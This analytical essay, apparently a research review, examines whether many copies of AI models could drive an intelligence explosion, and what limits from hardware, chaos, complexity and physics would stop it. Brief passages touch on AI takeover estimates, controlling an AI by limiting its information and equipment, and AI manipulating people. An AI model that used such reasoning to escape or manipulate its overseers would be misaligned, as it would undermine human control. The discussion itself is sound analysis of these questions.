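Jones's equation provides a test of George3d6's claim that seventy billion people would not be much better than seven billion. If the number of researchers rises tenfold along with the population, ideas at first arrive 10^m times as fast. The pace slows as new ideas get harder to find, but in the long run technology is 10^(m/b) times as productive as it would otherwise have been. The value of 0.5 for m is only an example of heavy duplication.

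| m | b | Discovery at first | Technology in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 16 times as fast | 100 times as productive |
| 1 | 3 | 10 times as fast | 2.2 times as productive |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 times as fast | 1.5 times as productive |

But more people also have to share the same land. If land's share of production is one-third, a tenfold increase in population cuts income per person to 46 per cent of its old level, and technology has to become 2.2 times as productive to make up for it. In the second row, seventy billion people would therefore be exactly as well off as seven billion, and George3d6 would be right about living standards. In the third row they would be about a third poorer, and in the first row 46 times richer. Kremer considers one-third a generous estimate of land's share. If it were one-tenth, people would be better off in all three rows.

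Poorer people may also invent less. If each person's chance of inventing something is proportional to income, and land's share is one-third, ten times as many people would at first have only 4.6 times as many ideas. Kremer calculates that total invention would fall only if the chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income.

The historical evidence therefore contradicts the claim that more minds would hardly speed up discovery, but it does not show whether people would be much better off as a result. Much of that doubt comes from the land each additional person needs, and this need would be different for minds that do not require food, such as AI systems.

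## How AI labour differs from human births

The 11 million people born each month would need about two decades to become researchers or engineers. A company that has trained an AI model can start another copy of it in seconds, and the copy can do everything the original can. People and AI copies also draw on different resources. Monthly births are therefore weak evidence about what millions of AI copies would add.

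### A newborn and a new copy

| | A newborn | A new copy of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $230,000 up to age 17 in the US | Almost nothing to start, then chips and electricity for every hour it runs |
| Time until useful work | About two decades | Seconds or minutes |
| Skills at the start | Almost none | Everything the original had learned |
| Speed of thought | Fixed by biology | Rises with faster or more chips |
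| Lifespan | About 73 years | No fixed limit, since the owner can save it, stop it and restart it |
| Resources | Food, housing, land, care, schooling | Chips, memory, electricity, cooling |

The cost of the child is the US Department of Agriculture's estimate for a child born to a middle-income couple in 2015. The cost of the copy excludes training the original model, which can take a developer months and hundreds of millions of dollars. But the developer trains the model only once, however many copies it runs, while every new surgeon has to go through medical school. A copy could in principle run forever, although companies usually replace their models within a few years.

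Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. Such minds can take in and produce information faster (current models read several books in seconds), think faster, hold more in working memory, move between computers, copy themselves exactly, and share what they learn. Exact copying and sharing differ most from anything people can do. If one copy spends a week learning how a firm keeps its accounts, the firm can start a thousand more that remember that week. However, a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn from. For example, a list of the patients a doctor treated doesn't show what would have happened without treatment.

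Biological minds have advantages too. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700, though a group of these chips serves many copies of an AI at once. Genewein and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people have to form deep, general ideas about the world because they can exchange so little information with it, and that a machine able to exchange much more may never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing seem to pick up at least some of our ideas, but they leave open whether that is enough.

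Exact copying also has a drawback, because copies of a model tend to miss the same things. Ten physicists have different educations and prejudices, so one may notice what the other nine missed. Adding another copy may therefore help less than adding another physicist.

### Counting the copies

Estimates of how many copies could run at once divide one quantity by another:

number of copies = computing power available / computing power one copy needs

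In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky made an early and influential estimate of how many copies of a human-level AI could be run. He assumed that training the first such AI, around 2036, would take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The training computers could then supply 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years, which is enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number is so large because training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. But both inputs were guesses about a system that nobody had built, and if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be a tenth as many copies.

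It is very hard to determine how much computing power one copy of an AI model needs, even for models that exist. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Other researchers base their estimates on the human brain, which they assume performs about 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI points out that by this method, OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would support only about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer. Current models use far less computing power than the brain is assumed to use, but they can't do everything a brain can.

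The other quantity depends on which computers one counts. Karnofsky counted those used to train the model. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post about such estimates, thought this number would matter for only a few months, because human-level AI would soon run on most of the world's computers.

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, from October 2026, gives the newest estimate. The memory shipped with the world's AI chips by the end of 2027 could, it estimates, run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they all used the best models, or billions if they used efficient open ones. The estimate starts from memory because a chip has to read a model's parameters from memory for every word it produces, and also store what each agent is working on.

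The world takes 3 to 16 months to produce 33 to 171 million babies. That many AI agents could start work immediately and would never sleep. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, compared with an employee's 40, so the agents would supply as many hours as roughly 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

Hours are a poor measure of work, though. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026, Epoch AI researchers gave six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the researchers set for an employee. Still, in a survey of 1,106 employed Americans that Epoch AI published in August 2026, one in five said that AI now did work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor.

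### Twenty-five times as many each year

The number of copies can also grow far faster than any human population. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimated that AI labour could grow about 25-fold a year. They multiplied two trends:

- Running a model of a given ability gets about 10 times cheaper each year. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about 4 cents, a 500-fold drop.
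- The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year.

If all the new computing power ran models of the same ability as before, there would be 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many copies after a year. The number of copies would double about every 2.6 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 25).

| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | 25-fold | 2.6 months |
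| Human research effort | 4% | 18 years |
| World population | 0.83% | 84 years |

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI research effort is growing about 600 times as fast as human research effort. This compares their growth rates, 2,400 per cent and 4 per cent a year, rather than the amount of work each does. At these rates, if AI did 1 per cent as much research as humans this year, it would match them in about 17 months.

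Data from 2026 broadly support the estimate. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. That is faster than the prices of electricity, batteries or DNA sequencing ever fell. Growth in hardware is harder to measure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from 2025, predicted that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. Individual companies can grow faster. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which is more than fourfold growth a year.

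Multiplying the newer price trend by 2.5-fold hardware growth gives 32-fold growth instead of 25-fold. But prices also fall when sellers compete or accept lower profits, and those discounts don't create extra copies. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the causes of growth directly. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar improves 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing a task needs to a third. Together these give 11-fold annual growth, which they round down to 10-fold, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. They think the true rate could be higher.

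A greater weakness is that the 25-fold figure assumes ability stays the same. It describes how many copies of this year's model a company could run next year, but by then many customers will want next year's model, which may need much more computing power. Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the same memory could run billions of small models but only tens of millions of the best ones. Falling costs still have a very large effect on work that an existing model already does well. On the conservative assumption that costs fall fourfold a year, Genewein and colleagues calculate that a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $15,000 in eight years.

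MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same choice as a reason to raise their estimate, because companies would use the computing power for fewer but better models only if this achieved more than running extra copies. They are right about the value of the work, but using computing power this way makes AI labour harder to express as a number of people.

### Workers who improve their own efficiency

AI labour could grow even faster if AI systems did the research that makes AI cheaper to run. Charles Jones's equation for the growth of ideas can describe this loop:

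dA/dt = d · L^m · A^(1−b)

For a whole economy, L was the number of human researchers and A the stock of ideas. Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of research labour is

L = C · A

As before, m measures how well the researchers' efforts add up and b how much harder new ideas become to find. Putting C · A in place of L gives

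dA/dt = d · C^m · A^(1+m−b)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

G = d · C^m · A^(m−b)

If m is larger than b, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and growth is hyperbolic even with no new chips. If m equals b, growth is exponential. If m is smaller than b, each doubling takes longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and that computing power stays the same. Its values come from research on other subjects. In that research, b was about 0.19 for computer chips and 3 for the whole US economy, while Kremer used 1.2 and 0.6 for long-run population history.

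| m | b | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 6.8 months | 3.9 months | 2.2 months | 2.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 7.9 months | 5.2 months | 3.4 months | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | Never |
| 1 | 3 | 4 years | 16 years | 64 years | Never |

In Kremer's model, new ideas increased food production, which let the population grow, and more people produced more ideas. This loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. AI labour can grow without more food or a decision to have children, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run.

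An invention can speed up the work of its own inventors without setting off an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably saved time for the engineers designing the next photocopier, but far too little to keep the loop going. For growth to speed up, doubling the research effort has to more than double the efficiency of the software, which means that m must exceed b. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that studies of several kinds of software generally find that it does, but they put the chance that AI research would speed up in this way at only about even.

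Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because A measures how efficiently the copies run and not how intelligent they are. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter generations

The equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small gain went straight back into research. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and in August 2026 he showed that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

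In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in which AI systems design faster computers and each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. The first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, and the third takes half a year. As in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many doublings would fit into 4 years.

Ord's theorem states exactly when this can happen. If T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on are the lengths of successive turns, ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

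- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and
- the gains from all the turns together exceed every limit.

If the times the turns take add up to a finite number, infinitely many turns happen before some date, and by then the gains have passed every level. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many turns can happen before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite.

Shrinking generation times are not enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. Suppose the generations take 2 years, 1 year, ⅔ of a year, ½ a year and so on, with the nth taking 2/n years. The times keep shrinking, as in Solomonoff's example, but a hundred generations take about 10 years, a million take about 29, and the total grows without limit.

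Large gains per turn cannot make up for slow turns either. Suppose each turn adds the square of the current ability. Starting from 1, ability grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If each turn takes a year, ability has grown more than three-million-fold after five years, but it remains finite at every later date. The continuous version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one year. So the condition that m exceeds b leads to infinite ability in finite time only if generation times also shrink fast enough.

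Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Some improvement loops, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, take decades. Improving the main training process takes months. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but this software is a small part of what makes a model good, and Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while generation times fell, continue at a steady, very high percentage rate once they reached a minimum, and finally level off.

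If each generation takes some minimum time, speed can't become infinite, but it could still grow extremely fast. Suppose each doubling in Solomonoff's example takes at least a month. After four years, when speed would otherwise have become infinite, it is 64 times the original. It then doubles every month, growing 4,096-fold each year. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, because a decade of AI progress would happen every year.

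Ord's results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise from the data. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many people would see hyperbolic growth, but the measure would never reach infinity even if this pattern continued indefinitely. Without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that it will reach infinity. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

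### Chips, memory, power and money

AI systems need hardware rather than farmland, and the limits on hardware are already visible. Epoch AI calculates that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. It also puts worldwide investment by AI companies and their computing suppliers at nearly $1 trillion a year.

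Spending on this scale cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long. After five years, $1 trillion would become about $98 trillion, most of what the world economy now produces. Unless AI has greatly enlarged the economy by then, growth in the number of copies will have to come mainly from better chips and software. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that these cut costs about fourfold a year, so the number of copies would double every six months. Doubling would take more than twice as long as under the 25-fold estimate, but would still be about 170 times as fast as for the human population.

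The leading AI companies could reach a limit sooner. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the world total by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects they may hold a much larger share within a few years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as factories make chips.

Memory is particularly scarce. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 per cent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processors. AI companies now compete with makers of ordinary electronics for factory space. In November 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI. A new memory factory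 takes years to build, however much money is available.

Electricity is another limit. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before running into power shortages or other obstacles, probably within a decade.

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and each copy a laboratory runs leaves less for them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments limit AI research more than ideas do, so a laboratory should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher. That conclusion is too strong if a copy can find a bug that would have wasted a thousand hours of computing. But because copies and experiments share computing power, the number of copies may matter less than how well they judge which experiments will work. The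 need for experiments also weakens the equation for AI labour, which assumes that the copies can use all of C for thinking.

Finally, the economist Phil Trammell argues in a report published by Epoch AI in July 2026 that millions of virtual researchers may achieve only as much as someone can split into separate tasks, coordinate and put back together. A low m in Jones's equation roughly represents this limit. If m is 0.5, a million times as many researchers together work only a thousand times as fast. AI systems may get better at organising themselves, but they would have to learn this too.

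### Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions

Thorstad makes the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. He grants that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times greater. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Human population also seemed to be heading for infinity until its growth slowed.

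Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He is right that replacing human researchers with AI systems would not make the remaining problems easier. But Jones's equation already allows for this through b, and growth still speeds up if m is larger than b. Diminishing returns therefore rule out an explosion only if they are steep enough.

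His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. Amdahl's law applies to algorithms as well as to research projects. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and transistors are already only about ten atoms wide. The shortages of 2026 support his argument, though they limit hardware growth more than software growth.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He reports that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

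Ord's paper contains a partial reply to this objection. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly when measured by rating, but exponentially when measured by odds. The better measure depends on what one wants to know, and neither shows how much better the program would be at research. The objection still holds against the assumption that doubling computing power doubles intelligence.

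Thorstad also objects that Chalmers relies on a single example, the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. One early success cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of improvement. Ord's mathematics supports this objection, but the same objection applies to anyone who treats a few years of slower progress as proof that an explosion is impossible.

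AI could transform research without the growth that Thorstad doubts. In the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires a 600-fold increase in total research effort, or roughly one doubling a year. Even the paper's conservative scenario, in which AI does not speed up its own development and growth slows to fivefold a year, provides far more than that. Because the model covers only thinking, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment. That figure is a guess about how well extra thinking can make up for slow experiments.

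## The limits no intelligence can cross, and how far off they are

Even an enormous number of very fast AI copies could not do some things. Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on any superintelligence into six kinds: physics, real time, moving matter, ignorance, computational complexity and logic. The importance of these limits depends on how close they come to anything people hope or fear an AI will do.

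### Light, metal and lost plays

The speed of light is the most familiar physical limit. A signal needs at least 0.11 seconds to travel from London to Sydney and back. For an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person, that delay would be like a person waiting more than thirty hours for a reply, so copies in the two cities could hardly think as one mind. Other laws limit how fast a given mass can compute and how much information a given space can hold.

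When no simulation of a process is accurate enough to replace observing it, researchers have to wait for it to happen. For example, nobody can observe how a child's upbringing affects their old age until the child is old.

The standard process for separating aluminium from its ore requires at least 6 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram, and good smelters use about 13. Even the best possible engineer could therefore cut the electricity this process uses by only about half. But melting down old cans takes about 5 per cent as much energy as making new metal, so someone who doesn't care where their aluminium comes from can avoid most of the energy use.

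No intelligence can recover information that no longer exists. Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. If no copy or quotation of the others is left, no mind can work out their words. Intelligence helps when a trace remains. Vesuvius turned scrolls to charcoal in AD 79, but the ink was still there, and researchers have used machine learning to read passages of them.

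Logic sets some of these limits. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it cannot exist. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have found the same problem in collections of quantum particles and in swirling fluids. Even a being with perfect knowledge of such a system's present state could not work out everything about its future.

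Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a superintelligence could presumably do this for many more. Logic also rules out a perfect mind, if perfect means having the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The agent with that score is a mathematical object called AIXI, which no computer can run.

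### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Ignorance limits prediction most in chaotic systems, where small errors grow exponentially. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that if we know the present only approximately, we can predict a chaotic system's future, even approximately, for only a short time. This holds even for a mind with unlimited memory and computing power.

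*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) gives the clearest example. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. Suppose our estimate of the ball's path is off by a small distance e, in centimetres.

1. The disk is curved, so the ball hits it where the surface has a slightly different angle from the one we expected. The difference is at least e/2 radians.
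2. Reflection doubles this, so the ball leaves at an angle that is wrong by at least e radians.
3. Over the 5 centimetres to the next disk, the real path and the expected one drift at least 5e apart.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and by then nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk. Measuring the position more precisely would not help much, because quantum mechanics would make the ball's speed less certain.

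We could follow the ball for about three bounces with a camera that locates it to a tenth of a millimetre, and for about twelve with a camera a million times as precise. Each further bounce requires five times the precision.

### A forecast for next month

The same arithmetic applies to weather. If errors double every τ days, a forecast that starts with an error e stays useful for

t = τ · log₂(E/e)

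days, where E is the largest error we can tolerate. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimates that errors in AI weather models double about every 1.5 to 2.3 days. The table assumes 2 days, and a forecast that is useless once its temperatures are wrong by 3.2 degrees.

| Useful forecast | Largest error allowed at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.1 °C |
| 20 days | 0.003 °C |
| 30 days | 0.0001 °C |
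| 60 days | 0.000000003 °C |

Ten more days of forecast always require starting data that are 32 times as precise, and for the whole atmosphere.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict than this, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose halving the starting error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one day, the next halving adds half a day, and so on. Together, these improvements can never add more than four days, just as Solomonoff's endless doublings took only four years. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it is why meteorologists have usually put the limit of detailed forecasts at about two weeks.

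*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) challenges that figure. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times in 2020. They knew what weather had followed, so they adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecasts closer to it. This cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in a longer experiment the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. Nobody knows how to find such starting conditions without knowing the future. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent, so much of the adjustment had probably corrected faults in GraphCast rather than in the data.

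*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small, fast motions of the air. The models learn how these motions usually affect the large-scale weather without picking up the errors they cause, which may be why they forecast so well. Small errors grew much faster in the version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time than in the 24-hour version, and its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days rather than 9.3. A month of skillful forecasts from a model that lacks the butterfly effect is therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

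Claims about what is impossible in weather forecasting have been badly wrong before. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but about 40 years turned out to be enough.

Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a given day next July, but it will almost certainly be higher than in January. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such patterns. But in some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably.

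### Steering instead of predicting

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger concluded from the ball's unpredictable bounces that there is a limit to anyone's skill at pinball. He noted, though, that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to them. Readers on LessWrong thought this undermined his argument. One reported that professionals can keep playing for days without losing a ball, until they get too tired. If so, unpredictable bounces don't limit players to low scores.

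The objection is clearer if the ball can be steered. Suppose a camera locates it to a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet then corrects its path to the same precision. Each bounce increases the error from 0.1 to 0.5 millimetres, the magnet brings it back to 0.1, and the ball can keep bouncing between the disks for hours. Without corrections, a measurement that precise would predict the ball's path for only about three bounces.

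Engineers already do this. One commenter pointed to experimental fusion reactors, where fast control systems hold a very chaotic hot gas in place. The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* mentions a double pendulum, which swings chaotically if left alone but stands upright if its base vibrates fast enough. The commenter argued more generally that fast reactions, good predictions and strong pushes can partly replace each other.

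But steering requires measuring the system often and pushing it before the errors get too large to correct. This is easy with one steel ball and very hard with the air over the Atlantic. A small push can change the weather a great deal, but only after its effect has grown for days. Choosing a small push that would divert a hurricane therefore requires forecasting over those days with an error smaller than the push.

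Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. AI Impacts, which published their work, adds that unpredictable people might still be controllable. For example, parents can't predict what a toddler will do in ten minutes, but they can usually keep the child out of the road.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that the argument would apply equally to humans, who make plans that work in the same chaotic world. Chaos would keep an AI near the human level only if people had already found most of the regularities there are, which nobody has shown. Chaos is a good reason to doubt any plan that depends on a long, detailed forecast, but most plans can be checked and adjusted along the way.

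### Games that are already lost

Two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of twenty, and whoever takes the last match wins. The second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four each time, so a child who knows this will beat any superintelligence that has to move first.

One of Heninger's readers made the same argument about Go. If an average player starts with enough extra stones, even an infinitely intelligent opponent cannot win. Ord also counts unbalanced games among the things that would defeat a perfect reasoner. People already play games like noughts and crosses perfectly, so a better mind could not play them any better.

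However, a position that is lost against perfect play can still be easy to win against a person. Strong chess players often beat beginners after giving up their queen at the start. Outside the game itself, players can also look for moves that the rules do not mention. The same LessWrong discussion lists nine ways to get a high pinball score by cheating, such as opening the back of the machine with a credit card or gluing false numbers over the display. The reader who brought up Go concluded that we can control an AI by limiting its information and equipment. Another replied that people are giving AI systems as many advantages as they can.

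### Hard problems and good-enough answers

A host has 300 yes-or-no decisions to make about a party, such as whether to serve fish. Each guest names three wishes and will be content if at least one comes true. Can the host please everyone? There are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible parties, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the host could not check them all.

Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT. Most of them believe that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of decisions. This is the conjecture that P does not equal NP, which nobody has proved. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially, as 2^(cn) for n decisions and some constant c above zero.

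AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the stronger conjecture in October 2026, with methods whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential. Hundreds of results had assumed the conjecture. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of them still hold, with slightly different exponents, if one assumes an older and weaker conjecture instead.

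AI overturned a supposed limit on all minds, but its new methods don't solve any real problem faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method is faster than the best earlier ones. Even after he improved the method, and with only as many guests as decisions, the party would need about 2⁴²⁰ guests (roughly 10¹²⁶) for it to be faster.

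Complexity limits are weaker than they sound because they usually concern the worst case. Genewein and colleagues note that approximate answers often take far less computing than the worst case suggests. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard hard problem, yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 points. For a map of 1.9 million towns, they have found a route at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest. Predicting how a chain of amino acids will fold is also very hard in the worst case, at least in simplified models. But the proteins in living things fold reliably, which is part of why AlphaFold could learn to predict their shapes.

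The host can do fairly well without any thought. If the host makes every choice by flipping a coin, each guest has a one-in-eight chance that all three wishes fail, so on average seven-eighths of the guests will be content.

Sometimes even approximation is hard. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can *guarantee* pleasing noticeably more than seven-eighths of the guests, even at parties where the host could please everyone. Other tasks, such as finding the key to a coded message, need an exact answer. Code designers also choose hard cases on purpose, whereas the problems that arise in nature and business aren't chosen for their difficulty. Complexity is therefore a more serious obstacle to a codebreaker than to an engineer who needs a bridge that stands up, although nobody has proved that everyday codes are as hard to break as they seem.

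### How much computing a joule can buy

The physical limit on computing that people discuss most in this debate is one on energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k · T · ln 2

joules of heat, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature, 1.38 × 10⁻²³. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can pay for roughly 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

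Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this to estimate a limit on the energy efficiency of AI chips. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more, so the estimate assumes 10 erasures per operation. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times the 10¹³ or so that today's chips achieve.

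The result depends on several assumptions:

- The numbers have 8 bits. Operations on longer numbers erase more.
- The chip runs at about room temperature. Erasing is cheaper in the cold, but on Earth a refrigerator would use up the savings.
- The computer erases information as it goes. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run backwards, could in principle do better.
- Today's figure is a round number. Nvidia's H100 manages about 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule, which would make the remaining factor about ten million.

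Reaching this limit would also take a new kind of machine. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip can become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. If energy efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, as computing power per dollar has, the 200-fold improvement would take 13 years and the three-million-fold improvement would take 37.

Human brains are also far below the limit. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. That is about five times Forethought's figure for chips, but 600,000 times less than the maximum.

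Energy efficiency is only one way to get more computing. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, also estimates how much room there is for better software and more chips.

| Source of growth | Room left | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹²-fold | Training can become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip design | 10⁶-fold | Landauer's limit, without reversible computing |
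| Number of chips, on Earth | 10⁵-fold | AI takes 100 times its present share of electricity, and solar power raises the supply 3,000-fold |
| Number of chips, in space | A further 10⁹-fold | Collectors capture all the sun's light |

The software figure is the weakest. It starts from the guess that a future model will need 100,000 times as many operations to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. It then multiplies that by between 10,000 and 10 billion, because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible brain.

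A three-million-fold increase in computing can also achieve less than one might expect. Halving a weather model's grid spacing in all three dimensions, along with its time step, takes about 16 times as much computing. Three million times as much would therefore reduce the spacing from 9 kilometres to about 200 metres, which would be very useful but would not make it possible to forecast the weather a year ahead.

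The most distant limits are far above anything that exists, but exponential growth would reach them surprisingly soon. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10⁵¹ operations a second. Computers that doubled in power every two years would reach this limit in about 250 years, or in little more than 60 if they doubled every six months. Similarly, the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, people would have to cover the whole Earth with solar panels within 400 years, and within 1,400 years any new source would have to outshine the sun.

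Vinding allows that physicists could be wrong about such limits, since inventions have let people escape many supposed limits to growth. But those supposed limits were mostly predictions about food or minerals, and the evidence for the laws of physics is much stronger.

### Where an intelligence explosion could stall

An intelligence explosion would probably end before it reached any of the most distant limits. Ord lists six ceilings where it might stop:

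1. **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not forecast every chaotic system.
2. **Resources.** The solar system has one star, while the galaxy has about 200 billion. If a mind that used the whole galaxy would be more intelligent than one that used only the sun, reaching that level would take a very long time.
3. **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
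4. **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best use of the same computing power.
5. **Training data.** People never write down much of what they know, so an AI could be very intelligent and still lack skills that it had no way to learn.
6. **The starting point.** The first system in the chain may have faults that stop its successors before any of the other ceilings.

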